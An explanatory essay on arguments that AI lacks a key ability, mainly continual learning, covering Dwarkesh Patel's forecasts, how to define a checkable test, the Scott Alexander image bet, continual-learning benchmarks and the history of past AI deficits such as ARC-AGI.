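# Estimating whether a named AI deficit will be closed by scaling, scaffolding or modest research

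## The argument and the probability it depends on

A missing-ingredient argument is an argument that transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is far off because it needs an ability that AI lacks and will not soon get. "Transformative" usually means having effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. People have at various times proposed general understanding and reasoning as the missing ability. A current favourite is continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience after a system is in use, without losing earlier abilities. In two widely read essays from June and December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued that the automation of most office work will have to wait because AI models do not get better at a job the way a new employee does.

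Arguments of this kind share a skeleton. Let T be the outcome, D the ability and t a date:

1. T cannot happen without D.
2. AI systems lack D today.
3. AI systems will still lack D at date t.
4. So T will not have happened by t.

The conclusion follows from line 1, the necessity premise, and line 3, the persistence premise. Writers tend to say the most about line 2, often with examples of failure, but the argument is equally valid without it. Line 2 matters only as evidence for the persistence premise, and it is weak evidence without a view about how fast such gaps close.

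The slip from line 2 to line 3 is easy to make because "cannot" doesn't specify a date. Someone who says that language models can't learn from experience may mean the models now on sale, all models of this general design regardless of size, or anything engineers will have built by 2032. Testing a current model for an afternoon can settle the first claim. The argument depends on the third, which is a forecast and therefore requires a probability.

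### What a language model is, and why it stops learning

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one word or fragment of a word (a "token") at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that set how strongly each part of the network influences the others. The weights start out random. During training, software compares the model's predictions with an enormous body of real text, repeatedly adjusting the weights to make the right continuation more likely. Developers usually add a stage of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

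After the company releases the model, ordinary use does not change its weights, even when users praise or correct it. Within a session, the model can pick up a preference or a correction from its context window, the stretch of text it can draw on while it works. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an online essay, likens the result to amnesia and describes two powerful forms of memory, the weights and the context window, with no path from the window back into the weights. Products that seem to remember a returning customer keep notes in a separate database and feed them back to the model as text. In *Teaching AI to learn*, a good lay account of the problem, the news site Transformer compares this to the man in the film *Memento* who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself.

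The best-known obstacle to letting a model's weights keep changing after release is catastrophic forgetting. Training on new material tends to overwrite old knowledge stored in the same weights. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still occurs in large models. Users could also deliberately corrupt a model that updated on everyone's feedback. Losing certification may matter as much commercially. After release, a model accumulates test reports, security reviews and customers' own integration checks, all of which apply to a particular set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) treats the loss of that certification, rather than the computing bill, as the main drawback of learning after release. Providers therefore update their models centrally, at intervals of weeks to months according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*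 (2026).

A gap like this could close by several routes. Scaling means using more computing power, more data and more parameters (roughly, weights) while methods stay much the same. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel describes the laboratories' current bet that training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of simulated workplaces will overcome deficits that look fundamental, just as the supposedly fundamental problems of language processing were overcome. On that view, a model might never need to update its weights on the job, because a long enough context window could hold six months of work experience.

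Scaffolding leaves the weights as they are and changes the software around them, such as prompts, tools, memory files, and loops that let the model act and check its results. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports a test of scaffolding for this gap, in which agents built on Mistral Large attempted 97 tasks with and without a store of feedback from earlier work. Average success on a single attempt was 6.4% with no store, 10.3% with stored experience and 17.0% with stored instructions. But the share of tasks that the agents solved on all four of four attempts was 3.1% in every condition. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, another online essay, is more hopeful about notes and summaries. It argues that newer models handle them better and predicts that they will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

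Modest research means new methods that are the size of advance the field makes every year or every few years, short of replacing its basic approach. *CLaaS* (2026) and *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) are both about this size. *CLaaS* saves episodes from a model's use and replays them to update the weights, so that the model learns more from each scarce piece of real feedback. The second paper reports an experiment that wrote twenty facts one after another into Qwen3 models and tested whether each model could still use the earlier facts after the later ones were added. Models used a new fact better when the training examples varied than when they repeated it word for word.

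The persistence premise holds only if all of these routes fail until date t, alone and in combination, and any more radical invention fails too.

### Patel's argument

Patel formed his view by trying to use the models for work. By June 2025 he estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast to rewrite automatic transcripts, pick out clips and help draft essays. These are short tasks with language as both input and output, and he scored the models at five out of ten on them. It bothered him that the score stayed there. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things, thinking about what the audience liked and improving their own routines, but with a model he could only rewrite the prompt.

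Patel's analogy is a saxophone lesson. A child normally learns by blowing, listening and adjusting. In his version, each student is sent away after the first mistake, and the teacher writes notes for the next student, who tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. No set of notes, however refined, would produce a saxophonist. Patel granted that models do improve within a session. After he had rewritten a few paragraphs of a joint draft, the model's suggestions became good, but that understanding was lost when the session ended. Automatic summaries of a long session did not solve the problem either. He had seen the coding tool Claude Code undo a hard-won optimisation because the summary had left out the reason for it. He thought that using RL to train a model on each small part of an editor's job would require somebody to build a custom practice environment for every part.

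From this Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped that day, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had told him that white-collar work could be automated within about five years even if progress stalled completely. Patel based his disagreement on continual learning.

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) adds an inference from how the laboratories spend their money. Patel observed that they were paying a whole supply chain of firms to build environments that teach models to use a web browser or to build financial models in Excel, which he called "pre-baking". He argued that this effort would be pointless if a humanlike learner were close, because such a learner would pick up Excel at work as people do. If no such learner is close, then neither is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined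 as the ability to automate something like 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely. He illustrated the point with a dinner conversation in which a biologist described judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that this was a textbook case for training an image classifier. Patel thought this answer missed that workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each lab's way of preparing slides, and then another for the next small task.

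He considered the reply that teaching a skill once, centrally, is more efficient than having every copy learn it at every firm. He accepted this for using browsers and terminals, but said that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to a company and even to a particular day.

Laboratories know more about their unpublished research than outsiders do, so their spending on pre-baking is evidence for the persistence premise, and few versions of the argument offer evidence of this kind. The spending counts against closure in the next year or so, but it is much weaker evidence about 2030. If an Excel environment pays for itself within a year, a laboratory should buy it even when it expects a humanlike learner in three.

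In June 2025 Patel put even odds on AI learning on the job as easily and quickly as a human, in any white-collar work, by 2032. He thought this unlikely within the next few years because he saw no obvious way to fit such learning into current models. But he considered seven years a long time, since the first GPT model had only just appeared seven years earlier.

The replies to the essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site show how much the argument depends on that date. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, agreed with most of what Patel had written about present models and thought their only serious disagreement was over when continual learning would arrive. He gave even odds that it would arrive by the end of 2028. He expected research to speed up once AI could do the work of the best programmers, so that methods that seemed likely to arrive in 2032 would come years sooner.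 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, shared Patel's rough dates but disputed the diagnosis. He suggested that people on the job mostly notice that something went well or badly and update on it efficiently, and that RL could do the same for a model. Current systems are worse than people at judging their own work and need far more examples, but he saw both as differences of degree that were shrinking.

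Patel has since shortened his forecast by years. In November, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, wrote that he now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said at least the better part of a decade. Eleven days later Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still maintained that models lack basic learning abilities, and that OpenAI's GPT-6, which can solve famous problems in mathematics, could not be his video editor. He changed his forecast without revising line 2 of the argument, because he now expects research to move faster. In December 2025 he had found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's capacity to learn would work out how to build a humanlike learner. By November 2026 he expected automated research to compress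 several years of progress into one.

### The probability that is wanted

The missing quantity is the closure probability, meaning the probability that the gap, as defined by a stated test, closes by a stated date. Patel's even bet nearly has this form. He gives a date, 2032, and describes something like a test, in which an AI video editor understands his preferences, channel and audience after six months as well as a human would. Without the test, the probability would be hard to interpret. Patel himself predicted in December 2025 that laboratories would release something called continual learning within a year, that it would be real progress, and that reaching the human level might still take another five to ten years.

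Let p be the closure probability at date t. If the necessity premise holds without exception, which researchers dispute for continual learning, the probability that T has not happened by t is at least 1 − p. It may be higher, because T could fail to happen for other reasons. If p is 10%, there is at least a 90% chance that T has not happened by t. If p is 50%, Patel's figure for 2032, that minimum falls to 50%.

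People often offer one of two remarks in place of an estimate of p, but neither determines its value. One is that the problem is solvable in principle. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continually, regards catastrophic forgetting as "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He may well be right, but this claim gives no date, so it is consistent with either a 5% or a 95% probability of closure by 2030. In June 2025, Patel also said that models would eventually learn on the job, while arguing that this would take a long time.

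The other remark is that nobody has solved it yet, but this was once true of every gap that has since closed. Suppose two gaps are open today and both are solvable in principle, one with a 2% chance of closing in any given year and the other with a 50% chance. Within five years, the first has about a 10% chance of closing and the second about 97%. How long a gap has stayed open is some evidence of which kind it is, but "unsolved" alone doesn't specify how long that has been or how much effort has gone into closing it.

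Several kinds of evidence can narrow the range. One is whether AI later gained the abilities that earlier critics said it lacked. Others are how long the present gap has lasted, how much research has gone into it, and the trend in scores on tests that measure it. The cause of the failure also matters, because it affects whether more scale or better scaffolding could fix it. Forecasts by people close to the work are evidence too, though for continual learning they range from about a year to a decade.

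## Defining the gap so that its closing can be checked

Two forecasters who expect the same events can give very different dates for the end of a gap if they define the gap differently. In December 2025, Patel expected a product called continual learning to arrive years before AI could learn at a human level. His probability that AI would learn continually by 2028 would therefore have been high if that meant the product and low if it meant human-level learning.

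Estimating the probability that a gap will close therefore requires fixing a test, a threshold, a date and a rule on workarounds in advance. The test must be a procedure that someone could actually carry out. The threshold is the result that counts as closed. Without it, an optimist can treat every improvement as closure and a sceptic can treat every remaining error as persistence. Workarounds are ways to get the useful result without acquiring the human ability itself.

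The workaround rule is easy to forget, but it can decide the answer on its own. A bookkeeping program might store every correction a client has made and look them all up before each entry, without ever learning the client's habits as a person would. That program would refute the claim that firms will go on needing human bookkeepers because software can't learn a client's habits, but not the claim that software can't learn habits as a person does.

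Even careful forecasters can make predictions that are hard to score. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) looks back at a January prediction that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. A few months later the forecaster decided that the prediction had clearly failed, but found the case more ambiguous when trying to score it.

### Behaviour and mechanism

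Continual learning can be defined by behaviour or by mechanism. Under a behavioural definition, a system learns continually if its performance improves with experience and stays improved, whatever happens inside it. Under a mechanistic definition, the system has to change in the right way, which usually means that its weights change with experience as the connections in a brain do.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark from October, puts both into one equation. Let θ be the model's weights, s everything the system stores outside them (notes, saved procedures, a memory database), e a batch of experience and U the rule for updating. Then one step of learning is

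(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

In older research on neural networks, continual learning meant changing θ, and the difficulty was avoiding catastrophic forgetting. For agents built on language models, the exam's definition allows a change in θ, in s or in both. If the weights are frozen, θ′ = θ and any learning must change s.

A deficit can be closed on a behavioural definition and still open on a mechanical one. Suppose an AI video editor with frozen weights and excellent notes is as good after six months as a person would be. The behavioural gap has closed, but the mechanical one hasn't. The reverse also happens. Researchers wrote twenty facts one after another into Qwen3 models, changing the weights each time, but the resulting models wouldn't be good enough to work as editors. A mechanical definition needs its own threshold, because otherwise every provider that retrains a model after release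 has already met it.

For an argument about jobs, the behavioural definition is the right one, because employers pay for the work. The mechanism can still matter as evidence, since someone who thinks only weight changes could produce the behaviour has a reason to expect the gap to last. Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley who leads the other main benchmark for continual learning, keeps the definition and the forecast separate. In an August 2026 talk, which appears in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), he defined continual learning as learning on the job that needs few examples and stays stable over long periods, and he allowed any mechanism. But he also expects methods that update the weights to win in the long run, and would train models from scratch to get there. If notes turn out to be enough, they will meet his definition and show that his forecast was wrong, which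 could not happen if the definition required weight changes.

A behavioural definition can also be too loose. In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's Seed research group let models work for twelve hours in each of 134 environments and found that scores rose smoothly with time. The group's fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.8 gives about 30 points after one hour and 51 after twelve. If continual learning means only that performance improves with experience, this gap closed some time ago. However, trial and error on a single task would produce the same kind of curve even if the system kept nothing for the next task. A useful test specifies what the system should carry over, to which later work, and for how long.

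### The bet between Scott Alexander and Vitor

The best-documented attempt to test a missing-ingredient claim involved image generation. In June 2022, OpenAI's new image generator, DALL-E 2, was bad at compositionality, the ability to combine parts in the relations a description specifies. When Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid beside it, he got most of the pieces in the wrong places. He guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of this, probably within months. A reader, Vitor, thought this was naive because the failures came from the lack of "an actual internal world model". He thought truly fixing them was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI.

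Vitor's claim was about mechanism, but the two men agreed on a test of behaviour. Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* gives the terms. On 1 June 2025 they would take the best image generator that either could get access to, with Alexander choosing which, and give it five prompts:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
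- a man in a factory, in oils, looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- an astronaut in space who holds a fox wearing lipstick
- a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball, as pixel art

The model would get ten tries at each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was correct "in every particular". If the bettors disagreed, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern would judge.

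Three months later Alexander announced that he had won. He had persuaded Google to run the prompts on its unreleased model Imagen, and he counted the cat, the llama and the basketball as correct. Google's rules kept Imagen from drawing people, so he had replaced every human with a robot. The robot in the cathedral wore a little hat but did not look much like a farmer. He gave it the benefit of the doubt because the original terms had not asked for robots.

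His readers disagreed. Surge AI, which supplies human ratings to AI developers, asked ten of its raters to check the pictures. Nine accepted the best of the cats. They split five to five on the llama, because the object near its tail might have been a globe rather than a bell and might not have been attached. None saw a farmer or a cathedral, and most thought the ball was orange. When Surge AI had people guess the prompts from the pictures, nobody mentioned a bell on a tail. Alexander accepted a score of one out of five and agreed to wait.

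Surge AI's founder, Edwin Chen, still applied a strict standard when he graded newer models in January 2024, giving the best of them, DALL-E 3, two out of five. This surprised forecasters. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90% that a model would satisfy Chen during 2023. Forecasting a test result partly involves predicting how the judge will grade, which can matter a lot when the threshold leaves room for interpretation.

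The bet ran its full three years. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, from July 2025, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five prompts right on 1 June, each on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had won, and accepted the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

The result is strong evidence against Vitor's forecast. He had said that solving the problem would take something like human-level AI and had accepted these prompts as the measure, and a model well short of human-level AI then drew all of them. The result is weaker evidence about compositionality in general. Alexander tried a harder prompt, in which a fox with lipstick holds a basketball and reads a newspaper with a given headline while a raven with a key sits on its shoulder, and GPT-4o could not get it quite right. Alexander suspected a limit like that of human working memory.

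In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, accepted that Alexander had won the bet but thought he had claimed far too much. Marcus denied that AI had "mastered" anything. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, perhaps with extra examples made to fit them. He also found new failures within a few minutes. When he asked for five figures on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, GPT-4o got it wrong four times in a row. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten replied that many of the remaining errors were failures of drawing, not comprehension. Image models tend to set every clock to ten past ten, but when the reader asked for the clock as drawing code, the accompanying text made it clear that the system had understood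 which time to show.

### When a critic replaces the test

*My Bet*, the 2022 Astral Codex Ten post in which Alexander explained his bet, describes a recurring cycle. A critic lists tasks that a model fails and says they need true intelligence. The next model does them, and the critic lists harder ones. Alexander granted that the critic might still be right. If someone had fixed each silly mistake made by ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, one could still have said that it had nothing like human intelligence.

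Whether this is moving the goalposts, as people often call it, depends on who agreed to the original test. Vitor agreed to the five prompts and lost. Marcus had no part in the bet, and he had already argued in 2022 that the general phenomenon matters, not any particular string of words.

A new test corrects an old one when a system can pass the old one without doing what that test was meant to measure. If GPT-4o had succeeded because it had trained on the five prompts, the remedy would be five fresh prompts of the same difficulty. Alexander took a similar precaution in 2022, when he tried a newer version of GPT-3 on Marcus's old examples and added a similar question of his own to each. There is a little evidence of this sort for GPT-4o. Marcus got a correct picture of a nightclub scene in which a scientist held a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, and a commenter got one of a purple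 sphere stacked on a red block on a blue block. Two pictures are not many, but we would expect them if the model had learned to combine objects, and not if it had memorised five scenes.

Harder items change the claim. A critic who moves from a farmer with a ball to five figures in a fixed order, most with the wrong number of limbs or wheels, has raised the threshold, because the second involves many more relations at once. One way to check for this is to ask whether a system that passed the new test in 2022 would have impressed the critic more than one that passed the old test. Another is to give people both tests and see whether they also find the new one harder. For a missing-ingredient argument, the most useful check is whether the necessity premise still holds. An illustrator's job might well depend on getting the key into the raven's mouth, but it is much less clear that it depends on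 drawing five-legged dogs.

The harder claim may well be more interesting, but it describes a new gap. Anyone counting how long gaps last should record the old one as closed after three years and start a new entry in 2025. Recording the new test under the old name will make the gap seem never to close. Alexander made the same mistake in the other direction by using "master", since three prompts out of five was never a threshold for mastery.

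Marcus predicted that clear counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. "Easy" could become a threshold, because he also wrote that he had found half a dozen in under an hour, all of them obvious to a teenager. A tester could spend one hour with the best image model of December 2027 and count the counterexamples they find.

### How researchers test continual learning

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) tests AI systems on six sequences of related problems: fixing bugs in two software projects, mapping radio transmitters, predicting patients' survival from a series of medical studies, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting furniture sales. Each sequence has a regularity that no model could know from its training, such as a poker opponent who never folds. Experts in each field checked that the regularity was realistic and learnable.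 The researchers ran nearly every system through each sequence five times with its memory intact. They also ran it with its memory wiped after every problem, to measure how well it does without learning from earlier problems.

The difference between these conditions, as a share of the room left for improvement, is the normalised gain:

g = (reward with experience − reward without it) / (maximum reward − reward without it)

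In the database task, for example, the system answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon reviews with cryptic column names, and may run up to 15 exploratory queries for each. A right answer earns 1 minus the fraction of the 15 queries used, and a wrong answer earns 0. Halfway through, the database changes structure, so some of what the system has learned goes out of date. Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.551 per question with its memory and 0.205 without it. So g = (0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205) = 0.346 / 0.795, or about 43.6%.

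Claude Code's 43.6% is measured against a maximum reward of 1, not against how well a person would learn. Reaching 1 would require answering every question without a query, and even someone who knew the database by heart would need one query to count the rows. At one query per question, the reward would be 14/15, or 0.933, and the gain for this system would be 92%. Nobody knows yet how skilled people would score. Snorkel AI, the data company that helped build the benchmark, is still working on human scores for some of the tasks.

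Gain can also be negative. Over 120 hands of poker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the standard unit of stakes) when it started each hand afresh, but only about 115 when it kept a notepad on its opponents.

The gains averaged over all six tasks were modest. The table gives the best result and five others from the twelve systems that Asawa and colleagues tested.

| System | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
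|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history kept in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Mem0 (automatic memory store) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Whole history kept in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| ACE (playbook updated after each problem) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |

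The simplest method, which keeps the full history in the context window and adds no memory software, performed best. Asawa and colleagues concluded that it beats dedicated memory systems. It did beat the notepad and ACE, the most expensive system, but its advantage over Mem0 is less clear, since the two tied on the same model.

These scores are for systems from spring 2026. In late November, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed only the original twelve systems, with a best average gain of 24.1%. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra appeared only on the company's other leaderboards. The benchmark also has no scores yet for methods that update weights, the approach Asawa himself expects to work. Epoch AI's similarly named *CL-bench* page could be mistaken for a source of later results, but it tracks an unrelated test of whether a model can use new information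 in its context, such as the rules of an invented game.

*Continual Learning Exam* resembles a real job more closely. More than fifty professionals wrote 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments in the same job. In one, a chip engineer reviews what an upgrade to a processor design would involve, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, gets the result through a security review, and writes the notice of known faults for customers. The later assignments draw on the earlier ones. Each assignment has a checklist, with about 27 items on average, and a system must satisfy every item before moving on. Any assignment it never reaches counts as failed.

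The team tested 17 configurations, combining eleven models with four kinds of agent software, without changing any model's weights. The best configuration, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, cleared 42.2% of the 600 levels with one attempt at each. With feedback on a failed attempt and a second try, it cleared 47.7% and finished all five levels of 28 tasks (23.3%). The second try helped 16 of the 17 configurations, and the median gain across all 17 was 5.3 percentage points. The agent software also mattered a great deal. On the same six models, Hermes-Agent cleared an average of 28.2% of levels and OpenClaw 16.8%.

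These scores don't measure learning alone. The best system passed the first level of 86% of the ladders but completed only 23%. That drop need not reflect a failure to learn, because a system with a constant 75% chance of passing each level would complete about 24% of ladders (0.75 to the fifth power), and later levels also have longer checklists. As the team points out, measuring how much the experience helped would require running the exam again with the system's stored knowledge reset before each task. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) makes a similar comparison, between an agent that works through 100 subtasks in order and one that attempts each without experience of the others.

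All of these tests define continual learning by behaviour. *AhaBench* (2026) states the principle most directly: the benchmark fixes the experience and the later test, and the agent supplies the means of learning. If a system reaches a high score using only a long context window, it will have learned by these definitions, although some critics will probably say that it hasn't really learned. A complaint that the sequences are too short would be fairer, and Asawa and colleagues already list this among the limitations of their benchmark.

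### A template for a checkable claim

People who bet on AI progress have written some useful clauses. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* requires a robot to unload a dishwasher in less than 120% of the average human time, which rules out a robot that takes all night. It counts a gold medal in the mathematical olympiad only if the questions were clearly not in the training data. With a few additions, this approach gives a form that it should be possible to complete for any claimed deficit. The right-hand column contains the entries for continual learning, starting from Patel's example of an employee after six months.

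| Item | Continual learning |
|---|---|
| Ability, as behaviour | Getting better at a particular job by doing it |
| Test | AI systems and newly hired people do the same 20 office jobs for six months, with the same materials and feedback; managers grade the last month's work without knowing whose it is |
| Threshold | The AI's work is at least as good as the typical new hire's in 15 of the 20 jobs, and it can still do what it could do in the first month |
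| Date | 31 December 2030 |
| Workarounds that count | Notes, long context, overnight retraining, or being good enough from the start |
| Workarounds that don't | Engineers building tools or training environments for one particular workplace |
| Limits | No slower than 120% of human time, and no dearer than the human's pay |
| Fresh material | Employers' files that were not in the training data |
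| Judge | Someone with no stake, whom both sides name in advance |

The rule against engineers preserves the distinctive point in Patel's argument, that people pick up a job without anyone building a training pipeline for it. A system that is good enough from the start also counts, given the purpose of the claim, because an employer would not care that it had never needed to learn. A second run with the memory wiped would show whether the system had learned the job or could already do it.

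Perhaps nobody will want to pay for a six-month trial in twenty offices. A cheaper test would be whether any system improves as much as skilled people do on Continual Learning Bench, once the human scores exist. That is a separate claim and should get its own probability, presumably a higher one, because a sequence of 12 to 120 problems requires much less of a learner than half a year at work.

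## What became of deficits named in the past

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, the chief executive of Anthropic recalls starting on speech recognition at the Chinese company Baidu ten years earlier, when everyone said that the field still lacked the algorithms it needed. He made the networks bigger, gave them more data and saw them improve. Later, people cited Noam Chomsky to argue that a network could learn syntax but not meaning, or said that a model could produce a coherent sentence but not a coherent paragraph. By 2024 they were saying that the data would run out or that models can't reason. Amodei said that "each time, every time", the field had found a way around the problem or scaling had been the way around it.

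He granted that "nothing but inductive inference" supports the belief that the next two years will be like the last ten, and he could still imagine worlds in which human-level AI takes another century. His most recent example was the claim that models can't reason. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced working with Claude, which is now hard to reconcile with that claim.

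The argument gives no dates, though, which limits its use for estimating the probability that a gap will close. A gap that closes in one year counts the same as one that closes in thirty. Amodei also chose his examples from memory, and he runs a company that depends on the pattern continuing. A better test is to record when each gap was named and when it closed, if it did.

### Gaps that closed

Gary Marcus's question lists are probably the best-known cases. In January 2020 he gave GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had released the year before, the openings of simple stories to continue. In a story where two trophies were on a table and another was added, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It put the number of cookies on four plates with one cookie each at 24, and wrote that a person who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English. In The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, Marcus concluded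 that such systems don't understand what they are talking about, and that after billions of dollars it was time to consider different approaches. That August, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) reported similar tests of GPT-2's successor. GPT-3 wrote that someone who drank cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it had died, and that a lawyer wore a bathing suit to court.

Scott Alexander put fifteen of these prompts to a newer version of GPT-3 in June 2022. By his count in Astral Codex Ten, it got between five and seven of the nine GPT-2 prompts right, depending on how strictly one marks, and four and a half of the six GPT-3 prompts. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 answered all fifteen correctly. Marcus and Davis had borrowed one of the prompts, a story about buying Jack a toy top, from Eugene Charniak, who used it in 1972.

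Alexander's retest overstates the improvement because he used only prompts that the older models had failed. Marcus had noticed that GPT-2's answers varied wildly between trials, so it would probably have got some of those prompts right on a second try. If a model answers at random and is right half the time, it will seem to improve from zero to 50% when retested only on its failures. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist and Marcus's co-author, pointed out that this method also can't detect backsliding. On the full set of questions they had used for their article, he found that the newer GPT-3 gave fewer outlandish answers and corrected some mistakes, but also made some new ones.

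Luck can't explain GPT-4's result, since a model with an even chance on each prompt would get all fifteen right about once in 33,000 tries. Training on the prompts might explain it, because they had been public for more than two years. Commenters on the GPT-4 post argued about this. One reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Another pointed out that the published articles contained GPT-3's wrong continuations but not the right ones, so training on them would not obviously have helped.

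Winograd schemas took longer to solve. Hector Levesque proposed them in 2011 as a replacement for the Turing test. Each is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. If the councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, "they" means the councillors. If "they" advocated violence, it means the demonstrators. Levesque hoped that only a system with common sense could get such pairs right. By 2019, language models trained on many similar sentences were scoring above 90%, close to what people score. Marcus and Davis later helped write a paper on the test's defeat.

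The deficit in text-based planning closed faster, but less completely. In June 2022 Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested language models on a traditional planning exercise, rearranging stacks of blocks one move at a time, and GPT-3 solved almost none of the problems. In September 2024 the same group found that OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, solved about 98%. When the group replaced the names of the actions and objects with unrelated words but kept the logic the same, o1-preview solved only about half.

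The ARC-AGI tests have the best-documented history. François Chollet published the first version in November 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize (2024), from the foundation that runs the tests, reports that the best score in its competition rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% with a very large computing budget, just above the 85% that the foundation had set for its grand prize. The improvement came from reasoning before answering, and as late as March 2026 the newest models still did poorly on these puzzles without it.

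ARC Prize announced a harder version of its benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. The best competition entry that year scored 24%, at a cost of 20 cents a task, according to ARC Prize (2025). Systems with bigger budgets were already well ahead. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that by Christmas a start-up, Poetiq, had scored 75% on the public puzzles, well above the human level, by wrapping its own software around GPT-5.2. On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four competition teams had passed 85% on the private puzzles. The best team, Yi-Chia Chen's, scored 91.25%.

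ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced puzzles with small video games that have no stated rules or goal. A system scores 100% if it finishes every level in no more actions than the median person needed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports early scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. The best model in July, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.78% on the same hidden games.

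Much of the models' trouble with ARC-AGI-3 came from the software around them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes settings that let GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning between moves and compress long histories. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues made models write each game's rules as a program and check the program against what happened in the game. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached 99% on the public games this way, with no change to their weights.

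In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games with OpenAI's memory settings and 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard settings, which carry forward only the notes the model selects. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats the two scores as measures of different things. By December, the best scores under the two settings were 100% and 81.2%, respectively.

The three tests were beaten after about five years, 21 months and less than six months, even though each was meant to be harder than the last. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games it could finish. The foundation is now working on ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, which is supposed to test whether a system can invent new ideas.

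No single invention closed the recent gaps. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a top-ranked competition system that learns during a game only by keeping notes and files. The paper attributes the system's scores to many complementary choices in design and training. This matters for missing-ingredient arguments, which tend to assume that closing a gap takes one discovery.

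### Marcus's reply

Marcus answered Alexander within a day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*. He accepted that newer models handled some of his examples correctly and were more likely to get any given question right, but he saw "zero qualitative change". His article with Davis had sorted the failures into kinds, such as physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects, and he asked whether anyone would seriously claim that a model had solved one of these. He thought the models still lacked a working picture of the world, and that more text only made this harder to spot.

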